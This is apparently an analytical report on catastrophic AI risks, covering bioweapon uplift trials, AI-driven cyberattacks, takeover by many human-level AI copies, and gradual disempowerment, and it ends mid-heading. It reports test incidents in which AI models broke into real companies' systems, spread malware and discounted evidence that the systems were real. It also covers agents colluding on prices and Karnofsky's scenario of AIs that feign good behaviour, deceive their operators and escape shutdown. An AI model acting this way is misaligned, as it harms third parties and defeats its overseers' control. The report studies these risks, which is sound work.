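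In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete plan for making a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. The company adds that anyone with a perfect plan would still be far from able to carry it out, because the work is hard even for experts.

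In the second trial, ten biologists were asked to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They found the results about as good as those with earlier models.

In a different exercise, specialists in biological defence and related fields tested the model and consistently produced plans that they considered largely feasible. Anthropic assumes that these specialists could have done so without the model, so it mainly asks how much the model helped. The typical rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert.

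A later model, Claude Mythos 5, came closer to replacing specialists. Anthropic gave six teams 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with somebody skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world leaders in the field, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with a general microbiologist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

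When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Each exercise had only five or six teams, all of which used AI, and involved only written work. The exercises are still the clearest sign that AI can replace specialist knowledge, which Aum could not buy.

Five teams of three people, whom Anthropic describes as non-experts, used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported that it gave moderate to high help at most stages, but it helped least with obtaining materials and production, and every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic was more worried about groups with more money and staff. The card's summary says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would include a well-funded conspiracy.

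Anthropic's findings on its newest models are similar. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel ones, although the web page *Claude Mythos 5.2* acknowledges that people could misuse such models' biological abilities to create dangerous weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

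All these results come from the company that sells the models. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological), accepts Anthropic's conclusion about that model. But it notes that the conclusion is based on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and finds the lack of any independent check highly concerning.

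### Novices, experts and newer models

Failure to find an effect in novices says little about experts, because different things hold them back. Suppose that success takes both a good plan and the practical skill to carry it out, with independent chances *k* and *h*. The overall chance is then

*P* = *k* × *h*

Suppose AI raises *k* from 0.3 to 0.6 for everybody. A novice with an *h* of 0.1 goes from a 3% chance to 6%, a difference that a trial of 150 people would almost certainly miss. Someone with an *h* of 0.8 goes from 24% to 48%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same AI could look useless in one group and matter a lot in another.

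The effect on experts could also be small, since a specialist working in their own field might already have a *k* of 0.9. People with good laboratory skills who lack knowledge of a neighbouring field probably gain the most. Anthropic's crop exercises fit this, as do comments from several specialists who tested Mythos Preview and found that it helped most where they knew least. One of them warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

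Experts can also make better use of the same answers. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. For these reasons, a trial of experienced people in a real laboratory would be more informative than another trial of novices, but nobody appears to have published one.

The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues' participants used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, AI companies had replaced most of the models used. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Experts score about 0.22. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.28 with the help of 2025 models, while Mythos Preview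 scored 0.57 without human help.

That score has hardly changed since (0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1), even though Anthropic considers Mythos 5 much closer than earlier models to its threshold for novel weapons. A flat score on one test is poor evidence that progress has stopped. People also get better at using AI with practice, so even an unchanged model could help novices more in a few years than it did in 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expressed her doubts about AI in January 2024, before any of these trials. The laboratory trial partly supports those doubts for novices, but the crop exercises suggest that she may have underestimated how much specialist knowledge AI could supply.

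### What people can do at each level of harm

An individual with the right training and access can carry out a limited attack. The anthrax letters were one limited attack. In another, members of a religious movement in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984, though nobody died. Both fell well short of the thousands of deaths that count as mass casualties here. Attacks on this scale don't require AI, but AI could increase the number of people capable of them.

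States can go much further. Biopreparat's weapons were never used in war, but during the Second World War the Japanese army spread disease in China and killed thousands of people, by some estimates far more. A large biological weapons programme is therefore within human reach, provided that a government runs it.

It is harder to judge whether the well-resourced conspiracy could do the same. Aum is the only private group known to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological weapons, and its failure alone is weak evidence that another group would fail. The reasons it failed are stronger evidence, because the same problems of skill and secrecy also troubled state programmes. With ten times Aum's money and twice its time, the conspiracy could recruit more experienced people, but it would have to keep far more of them quiet than Aum did. Bleek notes that repeated failures did not deter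 the cult, so a similar group might keep trying until the police stopped it.

No private group has caused a pandemic, and no government is known to have started one deliberately. Part of the reason may be that hardly anybody wants to, since a pandemic would also reach the attackers and the people they care about. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record whether a private group could cause one with human skill alone. We cannot tell from the trials either, because they tested written plans and separate laboratory tasks. Causing human extinction by disease would be even harder. If AI does enable a private group to cause a pandemic, it is likely to help trained biologists with laboratories first, and no published laboratory trial has yet studied them.

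## Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Breaking into computers takes no laboratory or rare materials, and states and criminals have done it for decades. The most expensive attack so far began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, when malicious software later named NotPetya spread to at least 65 countries and made infected computers unusable. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

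### What NotPetya did

NotPetya disrupted banks, hospitals, airports, power companies and much of the government in Ukraine. Staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to measure radiation by hand. Abroad, the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million.

The usual estimate of the total damage, about $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The six companies with the largest published losses account for only about $2.3 billion of it, so the evidence for most of the total is weaker. Even the full $10 billion was only about one hour of world economic output that year.

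The damage did not last, mainly because it was to data and software. Maersk's ships and cranes still worked, and the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Meanwhile its staff took bookings by hand and, according to its chairman, kept about 80% of the usual volume moving. Most other companies were not hit, so customers could go elsewhere and victims could hire outside help.

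NotPetya shows that a small state team of ordinary human ability can disrupt companies worldwide. It is weaker evidence of the maximum damage such a team could cause, because the attackers were probably targeting Ukraine. The victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft, which suggests that the attackers did not intend the malware to spread so far.

Private groups have disrupted infrastructure too. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The well-resourced conspiracy could afford far more expertise than that gang had. But its members would have no government to protect them from arrest, unlike the six Russian officers, whom no court has been able to try.

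### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI has recently made such attacks cheaper. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, describes attackers who use AI agents to do much of the work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September. The agents worked faster than people, cost little and could search continuously. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

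The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). From April to June it had received fewer than 200 a month. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily average rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52.

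These figures do not measure AI's effect directly. Observers think AI helped with many of the breaches, but the regulator did not count how many. Several customers of a cloud provider may each report the same attack, so the count can overstate the number of attacks, but it also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. It covers stolen data rather than interrupted services. Of the 830 cases, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each.

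The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI because an executive order required agencies to use the phrase, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI did not name the culprits or the agencies attacked. Computer outages had disrupted services across the United States some weeks earlier, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

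An attack on an energy company does not necessarily cause a power cut. The FBI's warning concerns intruders who get into networks and take data, and it reports no loss of electricity, water or fuel. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

Familiar attacks become more dangerous when AI lets many more people carry them out. *FBI warning* (2026), an earlier FBI notice reprinted by the local news site JC Post, says that one freely available tool lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Criminals used it to steal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. The FBI's warning is compatible with the NCSC's point that the attacks themselves were familiar.

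### Stronger models in tests

The criminals in the NCSC's account mostly used cheap models. A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after government testers had tried much stronger models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best result had been a model's success against a small, weakly defended network.

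A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run typically cost $168 and took 15.4 hours (Zorz 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The conspiracy's budget for one person-year would pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. But attacking a real target would be harder in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' systems, did not use cloud services.

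The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery within minutes. That makes physical disruption by AI plausible, though a laboratory has no operators to step in and run the equipment by hand.

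### AI models that entered real systems

Some models also got into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had done so on their own. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records and soon found three incidents involving Claude. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model reached a working database, another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

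Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The search deliberately included many transcripts unrelated to hacking, so it does not give a success rate for attacks.

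Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. The testers had invented a company whose name matched a real internet address, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Until then, Google had been one of the few large AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta's models also reached real systems.

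The incidents show that models can break into some real organisations without a person directing each step. They are not evidence of superhuman skill. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as exposed login details, and a competent human intruder could have done the same.

They are also poor evidence of hostile intent. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the models had been told to attack and mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Google says Gemini stopped once it recognised its mistake, and does not regard the behaviour as misalignment (an AI acting on goals its developers did not want). Anthropic judged its own models more harshly, finding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though they had not tried to hide what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, motivated reasoning,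 and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

That willingness matters for accidents because a reckless agent can cause damage that nobody wants. The known damage was small: Google says its three companies suffered none, and no developer has linked its test incidents to a loss of essential services. Most of this evidence comes from the developers, although Anthropic planned an independent review with the evaluation group METR.

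### Could the number of attacks overwhelm repair?

A very large number of simultaneous attacks might do a new kind of harm, even if people could have carried out each one, because recovery depends on a limited supply of specialists. At its peak, Maersk's recovery centre had about 600 people working there, including up to 200 from the consultancy Deloitte. A thousand companies in the same position would need 600,000 people. The professional body ISC2 put the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024, and most of them already have systems to protect. Few companies are as large as Maersk, so this estimate is close to a worst case.

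A simple model of a queue shows how a shortage would develop. Suppose one repair crew needs *w* days on average for each job, and new jobs arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a day. The crew is then busy for a share *ρ* = *rw* of its time. If repair times also vary randomly, the average time from an attack to the end of the repair is

*T* = *w* / (1 − *ρ*)

Recovery time rises sharply well before the crew runs out of capacity. If jobs take two days on average and the crew is busy half the time, a victim recovers in four days on average. If attacks increase by 80%, the crew is busy 90% of the time and the average recovery takes 20 days. Once *ρ* reaches 1, the backlog grows for as long as the attacks continue.

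A country with many crews would follow the same pattern less smoothly. Suppose Japan's specialists could deal with 20 breaches a day, an invented figure. They would have coped easily with September's 10 a day, but by 16 October they would have had about 500 cases waiting. Attacks on services that depend on each other could also slow repairs, since the crews need electricity and telephones.

Defenders also have to repair systems before anyone attacks them. According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers so many old flaws that organisations must install a rush of updates. Using AI for defence is also difficult. David Chismon, another NCSC official, cites the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. A hospital must be sure that its AI agent will not switch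 off the wrong machine, whereas an attacker may not care if an agent breaks something. In September, Chismon expected AI to help attackers more than defenders for some time.

### Can ordinary security keep up?

The most reassuring evidence about repair is the recovery from an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected systems were running again. But CrowdStrike had found the cause within hours, and no attacker was trying to interfere with the repairs, so recovery from a deliberate attack could take longer.

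Prevention also limits what a large number of attacks can achieve. Suppose that a share *v* of organisations have a weakness the attackers know how to use, and that each organisation faces an average of *a* attacks, spread at random. If every attack on a weak organisation succeeds, the share of all organisations that suffer a break-in is

*v*(1 − e^(−*a*))

With *v* at 20%, one attack per organisation breaks into about 13% of them and five break into nearly 20%. Fifty break into hardly any more, because the attackers have run out of weak targets. Halving *v* halves the damage however many attacks there are. This is why it matters that the NCSC found ordinary practice would have stopped nearly all the autumn attacks.

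AI can also help reduce *v*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the team behind the widely used Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne still saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because a fix protects only the organisations that install it.

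The calculation treats *v* as fixed, which is reasonable for attackers who repeat familiar methods. A model that discovers new weaknesses raises *v*, and the Zero Energy result suggests that the strongest models can discover them. If criminals get models of that quality before organisations have improved their defences, the autumn attacks will be a poor guide to later ones. For now, the observed attacks fit the reassuring case better than the pessimistic one, which depends on a shortage of repair crews that nobody has yet documented.

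### Disruption and lasting collapse

Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine is a better test than NotPetya of what a determined state can do, because Russia has had a strong motive and years to try. In December 2023 a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia cut off about 24 million customers of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile network. The company restored its services in a little over a week. Russia has done far more lasting damage to Ukraine's power stations with missiles and drones. Ukraine had long experience of cyberattacks and a great deal of foreign help, so another country might recover more slowly.

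Cyberattacks can kill people indirectly. A London hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that a criminal attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death. No known cyberattack has come close to causing mass casualties.

A state programme could cause severe disruption without AI, and a well-funded conspiracy probably could too. AI gives less skilled groups some of the same ability, and could let any group attack many more targets at once than its members could handle themselves. No state or AI-assisted group has shown that it can cause a collapse from which a country does not recover.

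## Takeover by large numbers of human-level AIs

People choose the aim of a coup or cyberattack even when AI does much of the work, but AI systems might also try to take power for themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks ordinary human ability would be enough for this if there were enough copies, though writers who worry about such a takeover often imagine an AI far cleverer than any person. His 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, considers only whether AI systems would win, not why they would turn against people. Winning means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so the argument concerns the two highest levels of harm.

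### From training to copies

Developing a large AI model takes far more computing than running it. A company that has just trained a human-level AI therefore has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that a copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

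If training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies of the AI at once for the following year, each able to do whatever a person can do from a computer. The number of copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. In that year, they would do 30,000 times the labour that the well-resourced conspiracy gets from its members in ten years.

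Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for human-level AI, based partly on the human brain. Both are for an AI built around 2036, and nobody knows either precisely. The number of copies depends only on the ratio between them. If running a copy took ten times as much computing and training took the same amount, there would be 30 million copies.

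A company might also have spent all its money on training the AI and have none left to run it. That seems a small problem, since investors would probably pay to run an AI that could do most office jobs.

### What the world's chips could run

The research group Epoch AI has since published estimates based on real hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of memory chips between 2025 and 2027, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then estimate how many agents (continuously running sessions of a model) those chips could support. Because agents never stop, Li and Bye count each one as 4.2 full-time employees.

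| Estimate | Computers counted | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, about 2036 | Those that trained one model | 300 million | 1.3 billion |
| Li and Bye, strongest models | Chips made worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33 to 170 million | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the last figure an upper bound. The middle row is the better comparison, because a plot against humanity would presumably need the strongest models.

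Those chips will belong to many companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI, probably the largest user, accounted for about 28% of their total. If it kept that share and the five companies used every AI chip in the world, OpenAI could run 9 million to 47 million of the strongest agents. The real number would be lower because much of the world's AI computing power goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

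A single company will therefore probably run far fewer than 300 million copies in 2027, but it may reach that number soon afterward. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew almost twice as fast as computing capacity. If it kept growing 4.6× a year, a company would go from 9 million agents to 300 million in a little over two years.

The number of agents also depends on how much information each one has to keep track of. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a second on brief requests, but only 500 million on very long ones. At 35 tokens a second per session, that is enough for about 570 million sessions with brief requests or 14 million with very long ones. The number of agents that could work on a plan lasting months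 would be nearer the lower figure.

The hardest question is how much of this labour counts as human-level. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a programmer's daily work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. The final estimate was 7 million workers, and only for tasks that AI could already do. AI has improved a great deal since then, but in a November 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee on real tasks.

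Karnofsky's number therefore looks reasonable and may even be reached before 2036. It is less certain that the copies will by then be able to do everything a remote worker can.

### From copies to power

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people give AI systems most of their power by putting them into companies, vehicles and perhaps weapons, because doing so is profitable. The systems behave well while they wait for an opportunity. Meanwhile, they earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. They would also need a base where people could not switch them off, which they might get by winning over human allies or deceiving the companies that run them. Governments might then hesitate to attack the base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

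Karnofsky also considers a world where people restrict human-level AI to a small share of computers. A single AI that escaped control would then have plenty of unused computing power to expand into, so limiting the number of copies would not be complete protection.

People have managed some of this without AI. The Colombian rebel group FARC held territory against the government for about fifty years, funded itself largely with drug money and had close to 20,000 fighters at its peak, but it never took the country. Human groups can get money and a base, so the doubtful step is going from there to defeating everyone else. Hundreds of millions of AI workers could speed up weapons research, but they would still need factories, mines and power stations, which people could see and attack. Karnofsky calls the account speculative and offers it as an illustration.

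### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some small forces have beaten much larger societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three examples to dispute the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

| Commander | Own force | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
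| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, which was larger still | Spain in full control by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannon | Took many of the main trading ports for Portugal |

Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter, gives Cortés 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, which makes little difference.

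Better weapons helped the conquistadors, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo attributes the difference to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing new allies who help to win the next one.

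Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, including many of its leaders, and an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. Kokotajlo at first accepted that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three histories of the conquests. Afonso's campaign is the best answer to the objection, because it did not depend on disease. Cortés had also entered the Aztec capital and seized the emperor before smallpox spread through the country. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90%, a force facing a society 10,000 times its size would still have beaten the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size. That arithmetic is too simple, because an empire that loses most of its people may be unable to organise an army at all.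 Disease probably mattered more in the Americas than Kokotajlo allows.

A bigger difficulty is that Cortés depended on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so around 99% of his army was not Spanish. These allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and many were using Cortés as much as he was using them. The Spanish also left most local rulers in place for years. Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were essential and suggests that AIs might likewise end up in charge by advising one group of people in a contest with another. But on this account, 500 men came to lead one side of a war between forces of roughly equal size, rather than defeating an empire of millions on their own.

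Kokotajlo is less convincing about the choice of cases. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests by people from one small region within 30 years cannot be chance, and that the Americas had no other great empires for the Spanish to fail against. Kokotajlo had predicted a third case from the first two, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. When asked at the talk about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned six to twelve expeditions that found little and starved. Kokotajlo's defence accounts less well for other failures. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and only four of the about 300 men whom Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528 survived.

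The examples show that a group with a tiny share of the power in a region can end up ruling it, with advantages no greater than some people have over others. They are weak evidence of how likely this is. They also come from first encounters, in which one side did not know what the other was willing to do. The well-resourced conspiracy has as many members as Afonso had soldiers and far more money, yet nobody expects it to conquer a continent, because modern states know about groups like it. Human-level AI would likewise face people who had worked with it for years and read many warnings about it.

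### Would the copies work together?

The number of copies in Karnofsky's scenario gives them no advantage if they work toward different goals. He assumes in the essay that they would cooperate against people. The main reason to expect this is that developers build AI systems by similar methods, which may make the systems more like each other than like people. But even copies of one model can have opposing goals, as when two of them negotiate a sale for different customers. They would share a goal only if the model cared about something beyond its immediate task.

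Experiments on cooperation between AI agents give mixed results. *CooperBench* (2026), a set of more than 600 programming tasks, gave pairs of agents two changes to make to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that did both jobs. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had copies of one model play a game in which a player could give something up so that another received twice as much. Over several generations, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be generous with each other but copies of GPT-4o did not, so being identical was not enough to make agents cooperate.

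A third experiment is more worrying, because the agents worked together at other people's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude.

Newer models cooperate better on the work people give them, as the roughly 30,000 agents working inside Anthropic suggest. But people organised that work. In a revolt, agents would have to organise themselves around a goal that nobody had set, without their monitors noticing. The incidents in which models entered real companies' systems look more like individual agents pushing too hard to finish their own tasks.

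Large numbers also make secrecy harder. If each copy were as discreet as the most discreet conspirators in Grimes's examples, with a 4 in a million chance of revealing the secret each year, 300 million copies would produce about 1,200 leaks a year. This estimate treats leaks as independent, which they would not be, because copies would tend to make the same choice in the same situation. But with so many at work, almost every situation would arise for at least one of them. Testers can also put a single copy through thousands of situations and learn something about all the others, whereas police cannot test a human conspirator this way.

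Karnofsky expects warning signs of this kind but doubts that they would be enough. A few AI systems might get caught stealing or lying, and the world would keep using AI. Revolutions can also turn from grumbling to fighting very quickly when people see a chance of success. Wirecard's history supports his doubt, since investors and regulators ignored good evidence for years. However, some people profited from Wirecard's survival, while an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have more reason to act on a warning.

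### AI on the human side

People would have AI too, and if many companies and governments run their own systems, an AI that tried to seize power would face others of similar ability. At the end of 2025, the largest of the five leading developers had 28% of their combined computing power, so the other four developers' AI systems would outnumber its own by more than two to one.

Karnofsky replies that this balance would not help if AI systems in general wanted something different from people and were willing to combine against them. The outcome would then depend on the strength of all the AIs relative to that of all the humans. His reply is correct if the defenders' AI would change sides, but whether it would is the point in dispute.

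The chance that AIs from different developers would all join a revolt depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of five developers has a 20% chance of producing AI that would join. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five do so is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If one shared training flaw determines the outcome for all five, the probability is 20%. These numbers are invented, and people might need AI from more than one developer to stay loyal in order to win, but the example shows why using several developers helps only if their methods differ. Companies that train their models on each other's output, or copy each other's techniques, lose some of this protection.

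Takeover by human-level AI is therefore one of the pathways that need a large, obedient workforce, though the workers would be loyal to each other instead of to a human leader. No human group could assemble 300 million people who all kept the same secret. If the AI copies used their numbers to invent weapons that human researchers could not, the pathway would then require superhuman skill.

### Losing influence without a takeover

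People could also lose control of the world without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. If AI took over most of the work, that dependence would disappear. Small improvements in AI could bring this about without any single breakthrough.

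Firms need workers and customers, which gives people wages and some say over what firms produce. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so even an employer who would like to keep people has to do the same. As wages shrink, people spend less, so firms have less reason to produce what people want, and AI-run firms that supply each other make up more of the economy. People who owned shares or land could stay rich for a while, but only if a state continued to enforce the laws that protect their property.

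Culture depends on people to create ideas, like them and pass them on. A custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear with them. AI can already write, recommend content and hold conversations. If it wrote most of what people read and provided much of their company, ideas could spread because they suited the AI systems passing them on, even if they did people no good.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. German strikers defeated Wolfgang Kapp in 1920 because his government could not function without them. If taxes on people's work provide 80% of a state's revenue, a general strike threatens most of its income. If AI firms paid nearly all the taxes and that share fell to 5%, the government could withstand the strike. Some oil-rich monarchies already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' wages. Many fund generous public services but allow little political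 opposition, so people can live comfortably and still have no power.

Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. Firms that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit AI, and a government that no longer needs voters' taxes has less reason to refuse. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the economic losses end with people without jobs unable to afford what they need to survive.

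Karnofsky is less worried about such problems. In his 2022 essay, he accepts that mass unemployment and propaganda are real concerns, but notes that civilisation has come through world wars and great changes in technology and values without seeming close to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer to this, which is that states and employers still needed people throughout those upheavals. The historical record is therefore weak evidence about a world in which states and employers no longer need people.

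The main criticism is that the process would not run smoothly to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But AI development depends on investors, electricity, chip factories and political permission. Millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote and block roads, so they might stop the process long before they became powerless.

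*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this criticism by pointing to the pressure of competition. A country that slowed down would risk falling behind its rivals, so prevention would take international coordination as well as regulation at home. People might also notice the danger only after strikes and votes had lost much of their force. The criticism seems right about the early stages, when people have most of their power and the losses are easy to see. It is weaker if the losses come slowly and governments soften them with payments, because comfortable people have less reason to revolt.

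Even AI systems that faithfully served their users might not protect people's interests, because each could do exactly what its owner wanted and still contribute to a takeover. For example, an honest AI helping a manager cut costs might recommend replacing staff with AI.

The human precedents for this kind of takeover are groups that lost influence when others stopped needing their work. A well-funded conspiracy is a poor comparison because here there is no secret to leak and nobody to arrest. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820, and power looms replaced nearly all of them within a few decades. Most could not vote, and Parliament repeatedly refused their requests for a minimum wage. The weavers' children could at least work in the factories, which still needed people.

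## Extinction and takeover by a superintelligence

A takeover by human-level AIs would depend on their numbers. Other writers worry about a single superintelligence that could win by being far cleverer than people, and some expect it to kill everybody. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research institute, tried to work out how an AI could drive humanity extinct. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

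### RAND's three scenarios

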